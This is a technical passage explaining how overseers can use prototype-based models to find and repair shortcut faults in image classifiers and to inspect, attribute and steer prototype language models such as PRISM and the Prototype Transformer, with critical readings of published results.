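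It is harder to help overseers when the model is much more accurate than they are, as in the gestational-age trial. They can improve on the model only by recognising the minority of cases in which they would do better, and the explanations did not make the trial's ten clinicians significantly better at this. An organisation in that position should include the model alone as a comparison in its trial, vary the order in which people work with and without explanations, and look at each person's results as well as the average. If some staff catch fewer errors with the explanations, it can hide the explanations from them and keep the predictions.

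## Use prototypes to find and repair a fault

The clinicians in the gestational-age trial gained little from reading explanations one image at a time. Prototypes may be more useful for inspecting the model itself, since finding one bad prototype before deployment may prevent many wrong predictions. Rudin and colleagues argue that this troubleshooting makes models more accurate in practice, because developers who see what a model relies on can correct its data and training.

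A review has five steps:

1. List every prototype with its weights and the ten or so training images that match it best.
2. Have someone who knows the subject mark those that show a shortcut.
3. Add the shortcut to images of another class and see whether the predictions change, to confirm that the model uses it.
4. Set the weights of the marked prototypes to zero, or retrain the model with a penalty for using them. Retrain after a removal too if accuracy has dropped.
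5. Test the model on images without the shortcut. If it has been through retraining, list its prototypes again, because there may be new faults.

### PIP-Net on skin lesions and hip fractures

Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) tried this on skin images from the public ISIC collection in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*. Half of the pictures of benign lesions show a coloured patch for calibrating the camera, and none of the malignant ones do. A model can therefore score well by labelling every image with a patch benign.

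The researchers knew about the patches and had masks showing where they were. They counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20% of the places where it appeared overlapped with a patch. Of the model's 119 prototypes, 43 met this threshold. The researchers set the weights of those 43 prototypes to zero without retraining the model. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly.

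| Test images | Original model | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| All, unaltered | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Malignant, no patch | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, no patch | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Pasting a patch into malignant images lowered accuracy by 57.9 points before the removal and by only 3.6 points after it. This is strong evidence that the 43 prototypes accounted for most of the shortcut. The remaining drop could come from traces of the shortcut or from the patch covering part of the image.

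The last two rows show that even after the removal, the model does better on benign lesions with a patch than on those without one. The pictures with patches may show easier lesions, or the remaining prototypes may still respond to something that comes with the patches. Erasing the patches from those pictures and running the model again would help distinguish these explanations. The repair also did not make the model good at finding cancer, since it still misses about three in ten malignant lesions.

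The same researchers found a less obvious shortcut in hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital. Of the 42 prototypes relevant to a fracture, 20 responded only to a view taken in the emergency room when patients cannot move. Immobile patients often have a broken hip, so the view itself predicts a fracture. With those prototypes switched off, the model scored both classes zero on about half of the images with that view. PIP-Net can abstain like this because it counts only positive evidence, and its public code also sets weak matches to zero, as *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) explains. Abstaining is safer than guessing, but the model had evidently learned no other way to find a fracture in those images and would need retraining to read them.

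The review also exposed errors in the data. One prototype in the ankle model showed casts and splints, which meant that the collection contained follow-up X-rays it should have excluded. In another collection, a prototype for metal parts led the researchers to an image that someone had labelled normal even though it showed metal in the hand. Developers can correct such errors whatever kind of model they eventually use.

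### Expert marks in mammography

Developers can also discourage bad prototypes during training. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (*IAIA-BL*, 2021) first trained an ordinary ProtoPNet on mammograms and found that it was accurate but used medically irrelevant regions. Their own model, IAIA-BL, classifies the edge of a breast mass as sharp, blurred or spiky, then calculates the probability of cancer from the scores for those three types.

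A radiologist marked the informative part of the lesion's edge on 30 images. Training on these images penalizes a prototype of the correct type for responding outside the marked area, and a prototype of any other type for responding anywhere. For images without these marks, training uses the whole lesion as a rougher guide. The model's match score also changed, from the single best latent patch to the average of the best nine out of 196.

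The table compares the results on 78 test images. The ranking score measures how well a model ranks images of a given edge type above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other rows show what share of the 5% most strongly highlighted pixels is in the right place.

| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score for edge type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
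| Highlighted pixels inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| Highlighted pixels on the marked edge | 41% | 24% | 21% |

The improvement in location is large, with no measurable loss of accuracy on edge types. However, training penalises the model when the enlarged similarity map extends outside the lesion, and the researchers then use the same map to measure success. Such maps can be wrong, so researchers should run the pixel-removal tests described earlier on IAIA-BL before concluding that it ignores the surrounding tissue. The comparison with ProtoPNet also tests two changes at once, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the radiologist's marks. All the images came from one hospital system, so a shortcut in the training images would probably appear in the test images too.

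At predicting cancer, IAIA-BL scored 0.84, an unrestricted VGG-16 scored 0.87, and radiologists scored 0.91. The test set had only 75 images, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance. Barnett and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 may infer a patient's age from the density of healthy tissue. If so, part of its small lead comes from information that IAIA-BL is meant to ignore.

### Forbidden prototypes in ProtoPDebug

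Marking regions on images takes expert time, and a mark on one image gives little information about the next. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) describes ProtoPDebug, a tool that collects feedback on prototypes instead. It shows a person each prototype with the training images that best match it. If the person marks a match as a shortcut, the program cuts out that part of the image and adds it to a list of forbidden examples. The person can also add good matches to a list of examples to keep.

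Retraining then adds two terms to ProtoPNet's objective. For each class, the forgetting term is the highest similarity between any of the class's prototypes and any forbidden example, so reducing it pushes the most similar prototype away from that example. The remembering term rewards similarity to the examples to keep. The cycle of review and retraining repeats until the person finds nothing left to mark.

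Bontempelli and colleagues tested ProtoPDebug on five bird species, after adding a coloured square to the training photographs of three of them. With one forbidden example per colour, it did as well on test photographs without squares as a model trained without them. IAIA-BL's penalty did not achieve this even with annotations on every training image. This was an easy case, because the researchers knew the fault in advance and the model had only ten prototypes.

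They also tried the tool on natural shortcuts, using five species whose backgrounds are especially misleading. They measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and the share of the prototypes' response that fell on relevant pixels rose from 68% to 88%. Both measures got slightly worse for one species.

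The most realistic test used chest X-rays. The researchers trained the model to detect Covid-19 on two public collections and tested it on two others, where shortcuts specific to the training collections were less likely to help. Three rounds of correction raised F1 from a very poor 0.26 to 0.54. But if the score refers to the Covid class, a program that called every test image positive would get 0.51, so the corrected model was still far from useful.

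### Rashomon sets

Correcting a model with ProtoPDebug requires retraining it, which takes time and can change accuracy unpredictably. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) avoid this by preparing many alternative models in advance, in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*. A Rashomon set contains all models that do nearly as well as the best one on a given task. Their program, Proto-RSet, finds part of that set for a trained ProtoPNet by keeping the encoder and prototypes fixed and varying only the last layer's weights.

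The loss of a set of weights w is its total penalty for errors on the training data. Near the best weights w*, the loss rises by approximately ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*), where H is a table that describes how steeply it rises in each direction. The program accepts all weights whose loss stays below a limit, usually 10% above the lowest loss. Those weights form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around w*. To remove a prototype, the program keeps only the slice of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If the slice is empty, it tells the user that the prototype can't be removed without exceeding the loss limit.

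In a made-up example, two prototypes each have a weight of 1, and changing the weights by a and b raises the loss by ½(a² + 2cab + b²), where c measures how well one prototype can stand in for the other. Removing the first prototype means a = −1. If c is 0.9, the program can raise the second weight to 1.9, and the loss rises by only 0.095. If c is 0, the second prototype can't replace the first, and the loss rises by 0.5. With a lowest loss of 1.0 and a limit of 1.1, the program would allow the removal in the first case but not in the second.

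Preparing the set took less than 20 minutes for each of 18 combinations of dataset and encoder, and each removal took a few seconds at most. Accuracy held up even after the researchers removed up to 100 random prototypes. Removing the prototypes outright and refitting the other weights also preserved accuracy, but took far longer. An overseer without Proto-RSet can therefore use that simpler method.

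Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species and asked people recruited online to remove the prototypes that showed the squares. The 31 participants removed about 81 prototypes each and took 34 minutes on average. The table gives the computing time for their removals and the change in accuracy, with its standard deviation.

| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (points) |
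|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Weights set to zero, then retraining of the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| Weights set to zero only | almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug and much more predictable. The study is weaker evidence of how well people find faults. The researchers excluded another 20 people who finished the task but found fewer than three of the 27 clearest examples or removed more than two prototypes from photographs without a square. The results therefore describe only the more successful 61% of participants, working on a fault that is unusually easy to see.

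The study also does not show that the repair worked. The photographs used to measure accuracy had no squares, so prototypes that respond to squares would have had little effect on the results even before the repair. A direct test would be to put one species' square on a photograph of another species and check whether the model predicts the square's species.

In a second trial, Donnelly and colleagues reduced a skin-lesion model from 21 prototypes to 12, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. They wanted to remove one more prototype that seemed to show something irrelevant, but the program blocked the removal. When they removed it anyway and repeated the other removals, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They count the block as a success because it prevented that loss. But an overseer could reasonably conclude that the model depends heavily on something a doctor would not accept as a reason,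 and the next step may be to collect better data instead of keeping the prototype.

### How a repair can fail

**The encoder may still carry the shortcut.** Setting weights to zero in PIP-Net, or choosing a model from a Rashomon set, leaves the encoder unchanged, so it still produces the same numbers for an image with a coloured patch. Other prototypes can use those numbers, because a latent patch at the lesion may also depend on pixels far from it. Proto-RSet also evaluates models on training data that still contains the shortcut, so a model that ignores the shortcut completely may look too inaccurate to include. For this reason, Donnelly and colleagues raised the limit on the loss from 10% to 20% in their user study.

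**Another prototype may take up the fault.** In one of Donnelly and colleagues' bird models, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different. If both had responded to the same shortcut, the removal would have changed the displayed explanation more than the model's decision. Retraining can also produce new faulty prototypes. When Bontempelli and colleagues forbade the use of the tree branches behind one species, the model's next prototype for that species showed a chain. A penalty may also fail to remove the forbidden feature completely. After ProtoPDebug had applied one participant's feedback in the user study, 6.3% of the model's prototypes still showed coloured squares, compared with 0.5% for Proto-RSet.

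**The reviewer may not recognise the fault.** A person can mark a coloured square, but the networks that relied on JPEG compression had prototypes that looked like ordinary bird parts. Even with a trauma surgeon's help, Nauta and colleagues could not explain a few prototypes in the ankle model that responded to soft tissue at the top of the foot. Huang and colleagues found that the same prototype may match different parts in different photographs, so one picture can mislead. *ProtoMask* reports that the prototypes of the other models it tested focused mostly on the background, so a reviewer who marked everything that looked wrong might remove most of a model.

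### A before-and-after test

Ordinary test accuracy cannot show whether a repair worked. In the skin model, accuracy hardly changed even though the fault almost disappeared. To test a repair, an overseer needs images in which the shortcut is no longer correlated with the class, and should set them aside before anyone edits the model.

1. Make pairs of images that differ only in the shortcut. Add it to images of the class where it does not normally appear, and erase it from images that already have it.
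2. Run the original and the repaired model on every pair, and count how often the prediction changes. Do the same with a neutral mark of equal size, such as a grey patch. After a real repair, the shortcut should change no more predictions than the neutral mark does.
3. Compare accuracy on images without the shortcut, separately for each class, and count abstentions separately from right and wrong answers. Include images from another hospital or camera if possible.
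4. Go back to the original model and remove the same number of unmarked prototypes with similar weights. If that reduces the effect of the shortcut just as much, the marked prototypes were not the specific cause.
5. Train a simple classifier to tell from the remaining prototype scores whether the shortcut is present. If it succeeds, examine the prototypes it relies on, because they may have taken over the shortcut. Then repeat this with the encoder's output. If the shortcut is still detectable there, later retraining could bring the fault back, so the overseer should repeat the whole test after every update.

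## Build a language model whose predictions pass through prototypes

The models described so far choose from a short list of answers, such as 200 bird species or 13 ranges of gestational age. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from tens of thousands. Researchers first applied prototypes to text in classifiers, which have the easier task of assigning a passage to one of a few classes.

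### Text classifiers that displayed the wrong examples

*ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced a classifier that measures the distance between a passage and each prototype. It explains a decision by showing the training passages most similar to the most influential prototypes. The classifier detected propaganda as accurately as BART-large, a standard language model of the time, and in a user study its examples helped non-experts recognise propaganda in online news. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) added prototypes to larger language models while fine-tuning them for classification. *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) uses parts of sentences to explain its decisions.

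Das and colleagues described their explanations as faithful. In *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) found two places where the explanations of both ProtoTEx and Proto-lm differ from what the models compute. All three inventors of Proto-lm worked on this paper, so it partly corrects their own earlier work.

The first fault is that the displays pick the closest prototypes and ignore the weights, even though both models multiply each similarity by a weight and add up the results. Image interfaces that sort prototypes by score have the same fault.

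The second fault is that the text shown to readers plays no part in the prediction. Neither model has a projection step, so a prototype is a vector that matches no actual passage, and both models display the text of the nearest training passage instead. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and its displayed passage on two datasets, and it was above zero for every prototype in both models. This also undermines an earlier test of Proto-lm, in which Xie and colleagues removed prototypes and recorded how the prediction changed, because that test examined the vectors rather than the passages readers see.

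The proposed repair ranks prototypes by similarity times weight, bans negative weights and projects every prototype onto a training passage. On average, it raised Proto-lm's accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered ProtoTEx's by about 3. Some losses were large, although Koulogeorge and colleagues call them minor. In one version of ProtoTEx, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 66.7% to 53.0%, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers suspect that ProtoTEx loses accuracy because it does not assign its prototypes to classes, so the nearest passage may belong to the wrong class. They also acknowledge that the repaired models still depend on an encoder that nobody can read.

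### Why ProtoPNet's last layer is too large

ProtoPNet has one weight for each pair of prototype and class, so 2,000 prototypes and 200 bird species need 400,000 weights. In *PRISM*, a post about their prototype language model, Ley and Adebayo (2025) calculate that the same 2,000 prototypes would need 100 million weights if each of about 50,000 tokens counted as a class. Their largest model has 16,384 prototypes, which would need about 820 million weights, more than half as many as the rest of the model has. In small trials on children's stories, a layer of this kind also took up to three times as long to train to the same quality.

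PRISM avoids the extra weights by reusing the output layer that every language model already has. This layer takes the hidden state, a list of numbers that the encoder outputs, and multiplies it by a table of weights, W, to get a score for every token. PRISM's prototypes are vectors of the same length as the hidden state, so W can turn each prototype into token scores too. In the largest model, the prototypes add only 26 million weights, or 1.7%.

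### How PRISM splits a prediction

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Prototype Language Models*. For each new token, the model goes through five steps:

1. An ordinary transformer reads the text so far and produces the hidden state z, which has 1,600 numbers in the largest model.
2. The model computes the cosine similarity between z and every prototype p, which is zᵀp / (‖z‖‖p‖). It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Negative values become 0.
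3. The model keeps only the k highest similarities. In the largest model, k is 32.
4. It multiplies each of these k prototypes by its similarity a and adds them up. The sum, ẑ = Σ aᵢpᵢ, is an approximate reconstruction of the hidden state. The difference, r = z − ẑ, is the residual.
5. The output layer computes the token scores, called logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities.

Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the logits split exactly into one part for the residual and one for each active prototype:

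Wz = Wr + Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ)

The left-hand side is what an ordinary language model would compute from the same hidden state. After training, the prototypes therefore only divide the prediction into parts, without changing it. The parts would add up just as exactly if the prototypes were random vectors. The prototypes influence the model during training, by shaping the hidden states.

A made-up example with two numbers per vector shows why the residual matters. Let z be (0.8, 0.6). The output layer scores "cake" as five times the first number plus the second, and "dragon" as the first number plus four times the second. The logits are 4.6 and 3.2, so the model ranks "cake" above "dragon". The table splits these logits in two ways, each with one active prototype.

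| | Cake | Dragon | Cake's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (1, 0), similarity 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Residual | 0.60 | 2.40 | −1.80 |
| Total | 4.60 | 3.20 | 1.40 |
| Prototype (0.6, 0.8), similarity 0.96 | 3.65 | 3.65 | 0.00 |
| Residual | 0.95 | −0.45 | 1.40 |
| Total | 4.60 | 3.20 | 1.40 |

The second prototype is the closer match and supplies most of the score for "cake", but it supports both tokens equally, so the residual alone determines which one the model predicts. An interface should show how much the residual adds to the winning token's lead over the runner-up, because the residual's share of the winning score can be small even when it determines the prediction.

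Ley and colleagues illustrate the method with a children's story in which something broken can be fixed "with a little ___". The model gives high probabilities to "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience". One active prototype represents common phrases and supports "bit", another represents practical actions and supports "help", and a third supports "love" and "care". The published breakdown shows four prototypes separately but combines the other 12 with the residual in a single column, so it does not show how much the residual contributed.

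Although the similarities are never negative, a prototype can lower a token's logit because Wp contains negative numbers. Displaying only the favoured tokens leaves this out, as with negative weights in image models. Unlike an abductive explanation, the list of active prototypes doesn't guarantee the same prediction for other texts.

### Four training objectives and no projection

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

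- **Prediction loss:** the usual penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability.
- **Reconstruction loss:** the squared length of the residual, which encourages the prototypes to account for as much of the hidden state as possible.
- **First clustering loss:** a term that pulls each prototype towards the most similar hidden state in the current batch of training text.
- **Second clustering loss:** a term that pulls each hidden state towards its most similar prototype.

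The clustering losses follow the same idea as the two extra terms in Li and colleagues' digit classifier. With only the first two losses, the model would still learn useful directions, but they would not have to resemble any real text.

PRISM has no projection step. Ley and colleagues argue that a hidden state usually represents several possible continuations, although only one follows in the training text. For example, one of their prototypes favours "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio" after "The Riverwalk in San". They therefore treat each prototype as the centre of a cluster of similar contexts, not as a single case.

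PRISM therefore has a milder form of the second fault in the text classifiers, since the passages it shows readers play no part in its predictions. They are probably good illustrations, because in the larger models the average similarity between a prototype and its best match in held-out text is between 0.94 and almost 1. But "this looks like that" now means the context resembles the average of many passages, and a reader sees only a few of them.

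Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, labelled the prototypes based on their favoured tokens and some matching passages. It labelled one "psychological concepts", though the sample passages for that prototype end in "a sense of" and its favoured tokens include "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". The label "nouns that follow 'a sense of'" would describe it at least as well and suggest much less understanding. According to Ley and Adebayo, about 35% of the largest model's prototypes represent word forms and about 20% represent grammar, compared with 7% for medicine and biology. An auditor who reads all 16,384 prototypes will so spend much of the time on word endings and sentence structure.

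### What the prototypes cost

Ley and colleagues trained PRISM and ordinary models with the same encoder design on 10 billion tokens of web text. The table gives the models' average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and their perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

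| Training text | Parameters | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 44.23% | 42.91% | 21.45 | 23.56 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 46.20% | 44.88% | 17.83 | 20.22 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 47.35% | 45.22% | 16.18 | 18.38 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 48.89% | 48.95% | 15.24 | 15.96 |
| Nemotron | 1.6 billion | 49.67% | 47.32% | 15.50 | 17.90 |

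PRISM predicts text somewhat less well in every row. Its accuracy matches the ordinary model's only at 1.6 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, and it is 2.35 points lower on Nemotron, which includes code and scientific data. After 50 billion tokens of Nemotron, PRISM reached 49.75% accuracy and a perplexity of 15.26, slightly better than the ordinary model after 10 billion. This shows that PRISM keeps improving with more data, but not that it matches an ordinary model trained on the same amount of data, because Ley and colleagues do not report an ordinary model trained on 50 billion tokens.

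Tuning may also partly explain why PRISM matches the ordinary model on FineWeb-Edu. In December 2025, Ley and Adebayo reported 44.7% for PRISM at this size and 45.8% for the ordinary model, on a slightly different set of tests. The later paper uses a stronger PRISM run, but the ordinary model's prediction loss is the same as before. More tuning might have improved the ordinary model too.

The three smaller PRISM models keep 256 prototypes active for every token, far more than anyone would read. The 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu keeps 32, so its results are the most relevant to an overseer. It trained at 97.3% of the ordinary speed and used about 4% more memory. These models are small by current standards, but Guide Labs, where Ley and Adebayo developed PRISM, applies a related approach with named concepts at a larger scale in *Steerling-8B* (2026).

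### How much depends on the residual

Ley and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. To measure what each part contributes, they removed either the residual or the prototypes from the computation. In the standard model, which has 1,024 prototypes and keeps 16 active, removing the residual raised the loss by 0.636, while removing the prototypes raised it by 8.076.

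The full model's perplexity is about 3.5. It rises to 6.6 without the residual and to about 11,000 without the prototypes. The researchers conclude that the prototypes account for most of the prediction, which is right for these stories. But removing the residual nearly doubles the model's uncertainty about the next token, so an explanation that leaves the residual out can miss a lot.

The damage from removing the prototypes is also a poor measure of their quality. In a model trained without the clustering losses, removing them raised the loss by 7.921, almost as much as in the standard model. Yet those vectors hardly qualified as prototypes, since their average similarity to the nearest real hidden state was only 0.179, compared with 0.987 in the standard model. Removing any set of vectors that reconstructs most of the hidden state would probably do similar damage.

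Clustering makes the prototypes more specific. For each active prototype, Ley and colleagues ranked the tokens it favours and found the position of the correct token. They then averaged these positions, giving more weight to prototypes that contributed more to the correct token. The average position improved from 61.6 without clustering to 15.4 with it, while perplexity rose by less than 1%. In one example, where the next word in a story is "cake", the main prototype favours "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it.

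Changing the number of active prototypes has a less welcome effect:

| Active prototypes | Perplexity | Perplexity without the residual | Average position of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 15.4 |
| 32 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 43.1 |

Raising the number of active prototypes from eight to 64 makes the prediction depend much less on the residual, but it turns a short, specific explanation into a long list of vague prototypes. Perplexity is the same in all four rows, so a developer who checks only prediction quality would not notice the difference.

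The published removal results all come from TinyStories. Ley and colleagues report a small reconstruction error for the models trained on web text, but even a small error can determine which of two tokens with similar scores ranks higher. An overseer should ask for the removal test on the deployed model, with separate results for the kinds of text that matter. Ley and Adebayo explain that rare tokens need not go through the prototypes, so rare names and technical terms are obvious candidates.

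### Adding prototypes to a finished model

Adding prototypes to an existing language model would be convenient. Ley and colleagues tried this by giving a finished TinyStories model a PRISM output layer and training only that layer and the prototypes. They also tried adding a small adapter that can slightly adjust the hidden states.

| Model | Perplexity | Support from prototypes | Similarity to nearest real hidden state |
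|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, new output layer | 3.4 | 68% | 0.358 |
| Finished model, new output layer and adapter (best version) | 3.5 | 72% | 0.473 |
| PRISM trained from the start | 3.5 | 94% | 0.987 |

The third column gives the share of the positive evidence for the correct token that comes from prototypes rather than the residual. The converted models predict text as well, but their prototypes do not lie close to real examples, so the retrieved passages would illustrate them poorly. Retraining the whole encoder might give better results, but the published experiments leave the encoder almost unchanged. For now, an organisation that wants prototypes tied to training text has to choose them before it trains the model.

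The likely reason is that training from the start also reorganises the encoder. Ley and colleagues tested how well the similarity of two hidden states predicts whether they will share an active prototype, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PRISM's final hidden states scored 0.939. The ordinary model's final hidden states scored 0.597, and those from the tenth of its 12 layers scored 0.296.

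### Tracing an output to its training data

Training data attribution means estimating which training examples made a given output likely. It matters in copyright disputes and when an auditor wants to know where a false claim came from. The simplest method in PRISM looks up the passages closest to the active prototypes, which takes almost no extra computation. Those passages show what kind of context the model matched, but not that the output depended on them.

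A common way to estimate dependence is an influence function:

influence = gₒᵀ H⁻¹ gₜ

Here gₜ describes how a training example pushes the model's parameters, and gₒ describes how the output changes when the parameters change. H is a table of how steeply the loss rises in each direction, like the one Proto-RSet uses to find alternative models. For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion rows and columns. Nobody can invert a table that large exactly, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC.

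Ley and colleagues make the problem smaller by considering only how a training example would move the prototypes. For prediction errors, each training token affects only its active prototypes, so if 16 of 1,024 are active, the other 1,008 terms are zero. The program can store a short record for each token in advance and later combine the records with any output an auditor asks about.

The clustering losses also make H easier to invert accurately. Ley and colleagues prove that, with the active prototypes held fixed, the reconstruction and clustering losses contribute two components to H. One records how often prototypes are active together, and the other has a separate block for each prototype. Clustering strengthens the separate blocks. In the TinyStories models, the condition number, which indicates how much small errors can grow when a program inverts a table like H, fell from about 62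 million without clustering to 456 with the strongest clustering.

On a model with 124 million parameters, scoring the training text took 470 times as long with EK-FAC as with PRISM's stored records. Without the records, PRISM was about twice as fast as EK-FAC, so most of the speedup comes from preparing them beforehand. This helps an auditor with many questions more than someone with only one. The quick method kept about 80% of the sequences that the full prototype calculation placed in its top 5%.

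The rankings also overlapped substantially with those of EK-FAC, though the comparison used only five contexts. Ley and colleagues do not treat EK-FAC as ground truth, since it is also an approximation. A more direct test, which they call an important next step, would be to remove the highest-ranked passages, retrain the model and check whether the output becomes less likely.

The prototype method holds the encoder and the residual fixed, so even a perfect result would be incomplete. A training passage that taught the encoder to recognise a disease but barely moved any prototype would get a low score. An auditor can therefore use the method to find passages to examine, but a low score does not show that a passage had no influence on the output.

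### Correcting answers with prototypes

Each prototype adds a known amount to each logit, so developers can change its contribution without retraining the language model. In one experiment, Ley and colleagues left the 1.6-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained a small controller for each multiple-choice test. The controller learns from the test's training questions how to raise or lower each answer's score depending on which prototypes are active. The researchers compared it with a controller that uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks a finished model's hidden states into features.

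| Test | PRISM | With prototype controller | Change | Change with SAE controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41.86% | 43.24% | +1.38 | +1.51 |
| OpenBookQA | 35.20% | 37.20% | +2.00 | −1.00 |
| ARC Challenge | 30.38% | 31.50% | +1.12 | −0.94 |
| ARC Easy | 54.88% | 61.27% | +6.39 | +1.70 |
| Average | 40.58% | 43.30% | +2.72 | +0.32 |

ARC Easy accounts for more than half of the total gain, and the average gain on the other three tests is 1.5 points. The researchers excluded tests with only two possible answers from the average because neither controller consistently improved scores on them. The results show that the prototypes contain information a simple correction can use. They are weaker evidence that people could find and make such corrections themselves, since the program chose the adjustments using labelled questions.

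Overseers can at least inspect the corrections. On a question about what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED, the model first chose "white light", and the controller changed the answer to "heat" by lowering a prototype for colours and raising two for electricity and heat. The retrieved passages explain how a filament heats up. On another question, about what the green parts of a living thing absorb, the controller changed the answer from "carbon dioxide" to "light". One of the passages offered as evidence for that change describes solar cells, which fits the prototype but doesn't support a claim about plants.

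### Suppressing sexual content

Ley and colleagues also tried to stop a PRISM model from writing sexual content. They picked out 86 of the 16,384 prototypes (0.52%) by comparing each prototype's favoured tokens with a list of keywords. They then reduced those prototypes' contributions while the model wrote, and generated 50,000 pairs of texts, one text in each pair with this change and one without. Another language model, Mistral Small, scored each text from 0 (little or no sexual content) to 2 (substantial).

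The average score fell from 0.668 to 0.154, and the score for writing quality stayed at about 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. The table shows the results for texts by original score.

| Original score | Pairs | Scored 0 after suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,170 | 15,110 |
| 1 | 32,275 | 26,754 |
| 2 | 555 | 475 |

After suppression, none of the 555 texts that had scored 2, the worst score, still did, so the method clearly has an effect. But those texts make up only 1.1% of the sample, and most of the improvement comes from texts that had scored 1. Under the scoring guide, that score covers clinical discussion, policy debate and mild innuendo, much of which a developer might want to keep. Another 2,060 texts that had scored 0 scored higher after suppression.

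The keywords also matched harmless prototypes. One of the 86 favours "woman", "girl", "female", "male" and "transgender", and Ley and colleagues acknowledge that some others represent ordinary language about gender. They leave stricter filtering and human review for later work. An overseer should do that review before suppressing any prototypes, because suppressing the harmless ones could make a model worse at discussing women's health or discrimination.

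To suppress the chosen prototypes, the program subtracts five times each one's usual contribution, which pushes the text away from the tokens they support instead of merely removing that support. It does this even for prototypes outside the active set if they have some similarity to the context. At 20 times the contribution, sexual content almost disappeared, but the writing also became much worse. The experiment therefore shows that developers can steer the model with these prototypes, but not that the 86 prototypes caused the sexual content.

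Two comparisons would make the result easier to judge. The first would suppress 86 other prototypes with similar activity, as in the repair test for image models. The second would lower the logits of the same keywords in an ordinary language model. If this worked as well as suppressing the prototypes, they would offer little beyond a simple word filter. A person should also read a sample of the texts, since a quality score of 1 allows awkward phrasing and abrupt jumps. One of the published texts generated with the prototypes suppressed starts with a prompt about explicit content and turns into a confused description of camera settings.

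### Prototypes in every layer

PRISM explains only the last step, from the hidden state to the next token, not how the encoder arrived at that hidden state. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) instead puts prototypes inside every layer, where they control how information moves from earlier tokens to later ones.

An ordinary transformer does this with self-attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones. The Prototype Transformer, or ProtoT, gives each layer 32 channels, each with its own prototype:

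1. **Write:** The layer compares a token with the 32 prototypes and divides its information among the channels, giving more to those with similar prototypes.
2. **Average:** Each channel keeps a running average of what earlier tokens have written to it. An older token's weight shrinks by a factor β with every step. If β is 0.9, the weight halves after about 6.6 tokens.
3. **Read:** The layer compares the current token with the prototypes again and gives it a mixture of the channels' averages.

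Training adjusts these prototypes only to improve predictions, with no clustering loss or projection to keep them near real examples, so they are not stored cases. To find out what a prototype represents, the researchers look at the texts that activate it most, as they would with a feature of any other network. ProtoT is therefore not case-based in the way ProtoPNet is. Its prototypes do take part in the computation, however, and unlike PRISM's, they change the trained model's predictions.

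In the largest comparison, ProtoT had a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for an ordinary LLaMA-style transformer. Two other designs that avoid self-attention, Mamba and DeltaNet, scored 26.5 and 31.5. These figures are not comparable with PRISM's because the models differ in size, vocabulary and training data. A language model judged ProtoT's sample texts better than the ordinary transformer's, so the gap in perplexity may overstate the difference in quality.

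Long contexts are a bigger problem for ProtoT. When Yordanov and colleagues extended the context of a small model from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the ordinary transformer's perplexity improved from 62.7 to 61.9, while ProtoT's worsened from 80.7 to 83.0. They suspect that the channels are a bottleneck, since all information from earlier text has to reach a token through 32 averages. Doubling the number of values in each hidden state lowered ProtoT's perplexity to about 70 at both lengths, so the longer context no longer hurt performance but still didn't improve it.

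To measure how readable the prototypes are, the researchers had GPT-5.1 examine the ten texts that activated each one most. It found an average of 3.9 unrelated themes per prototype, compared with 4.3 per feature in the best set of SAE features from the ordinary transformer and 5.0 per attention head. ProtoT is somewhat easier to read than the alternatives, but a single label for a prototype will usually leave out several of its themes.

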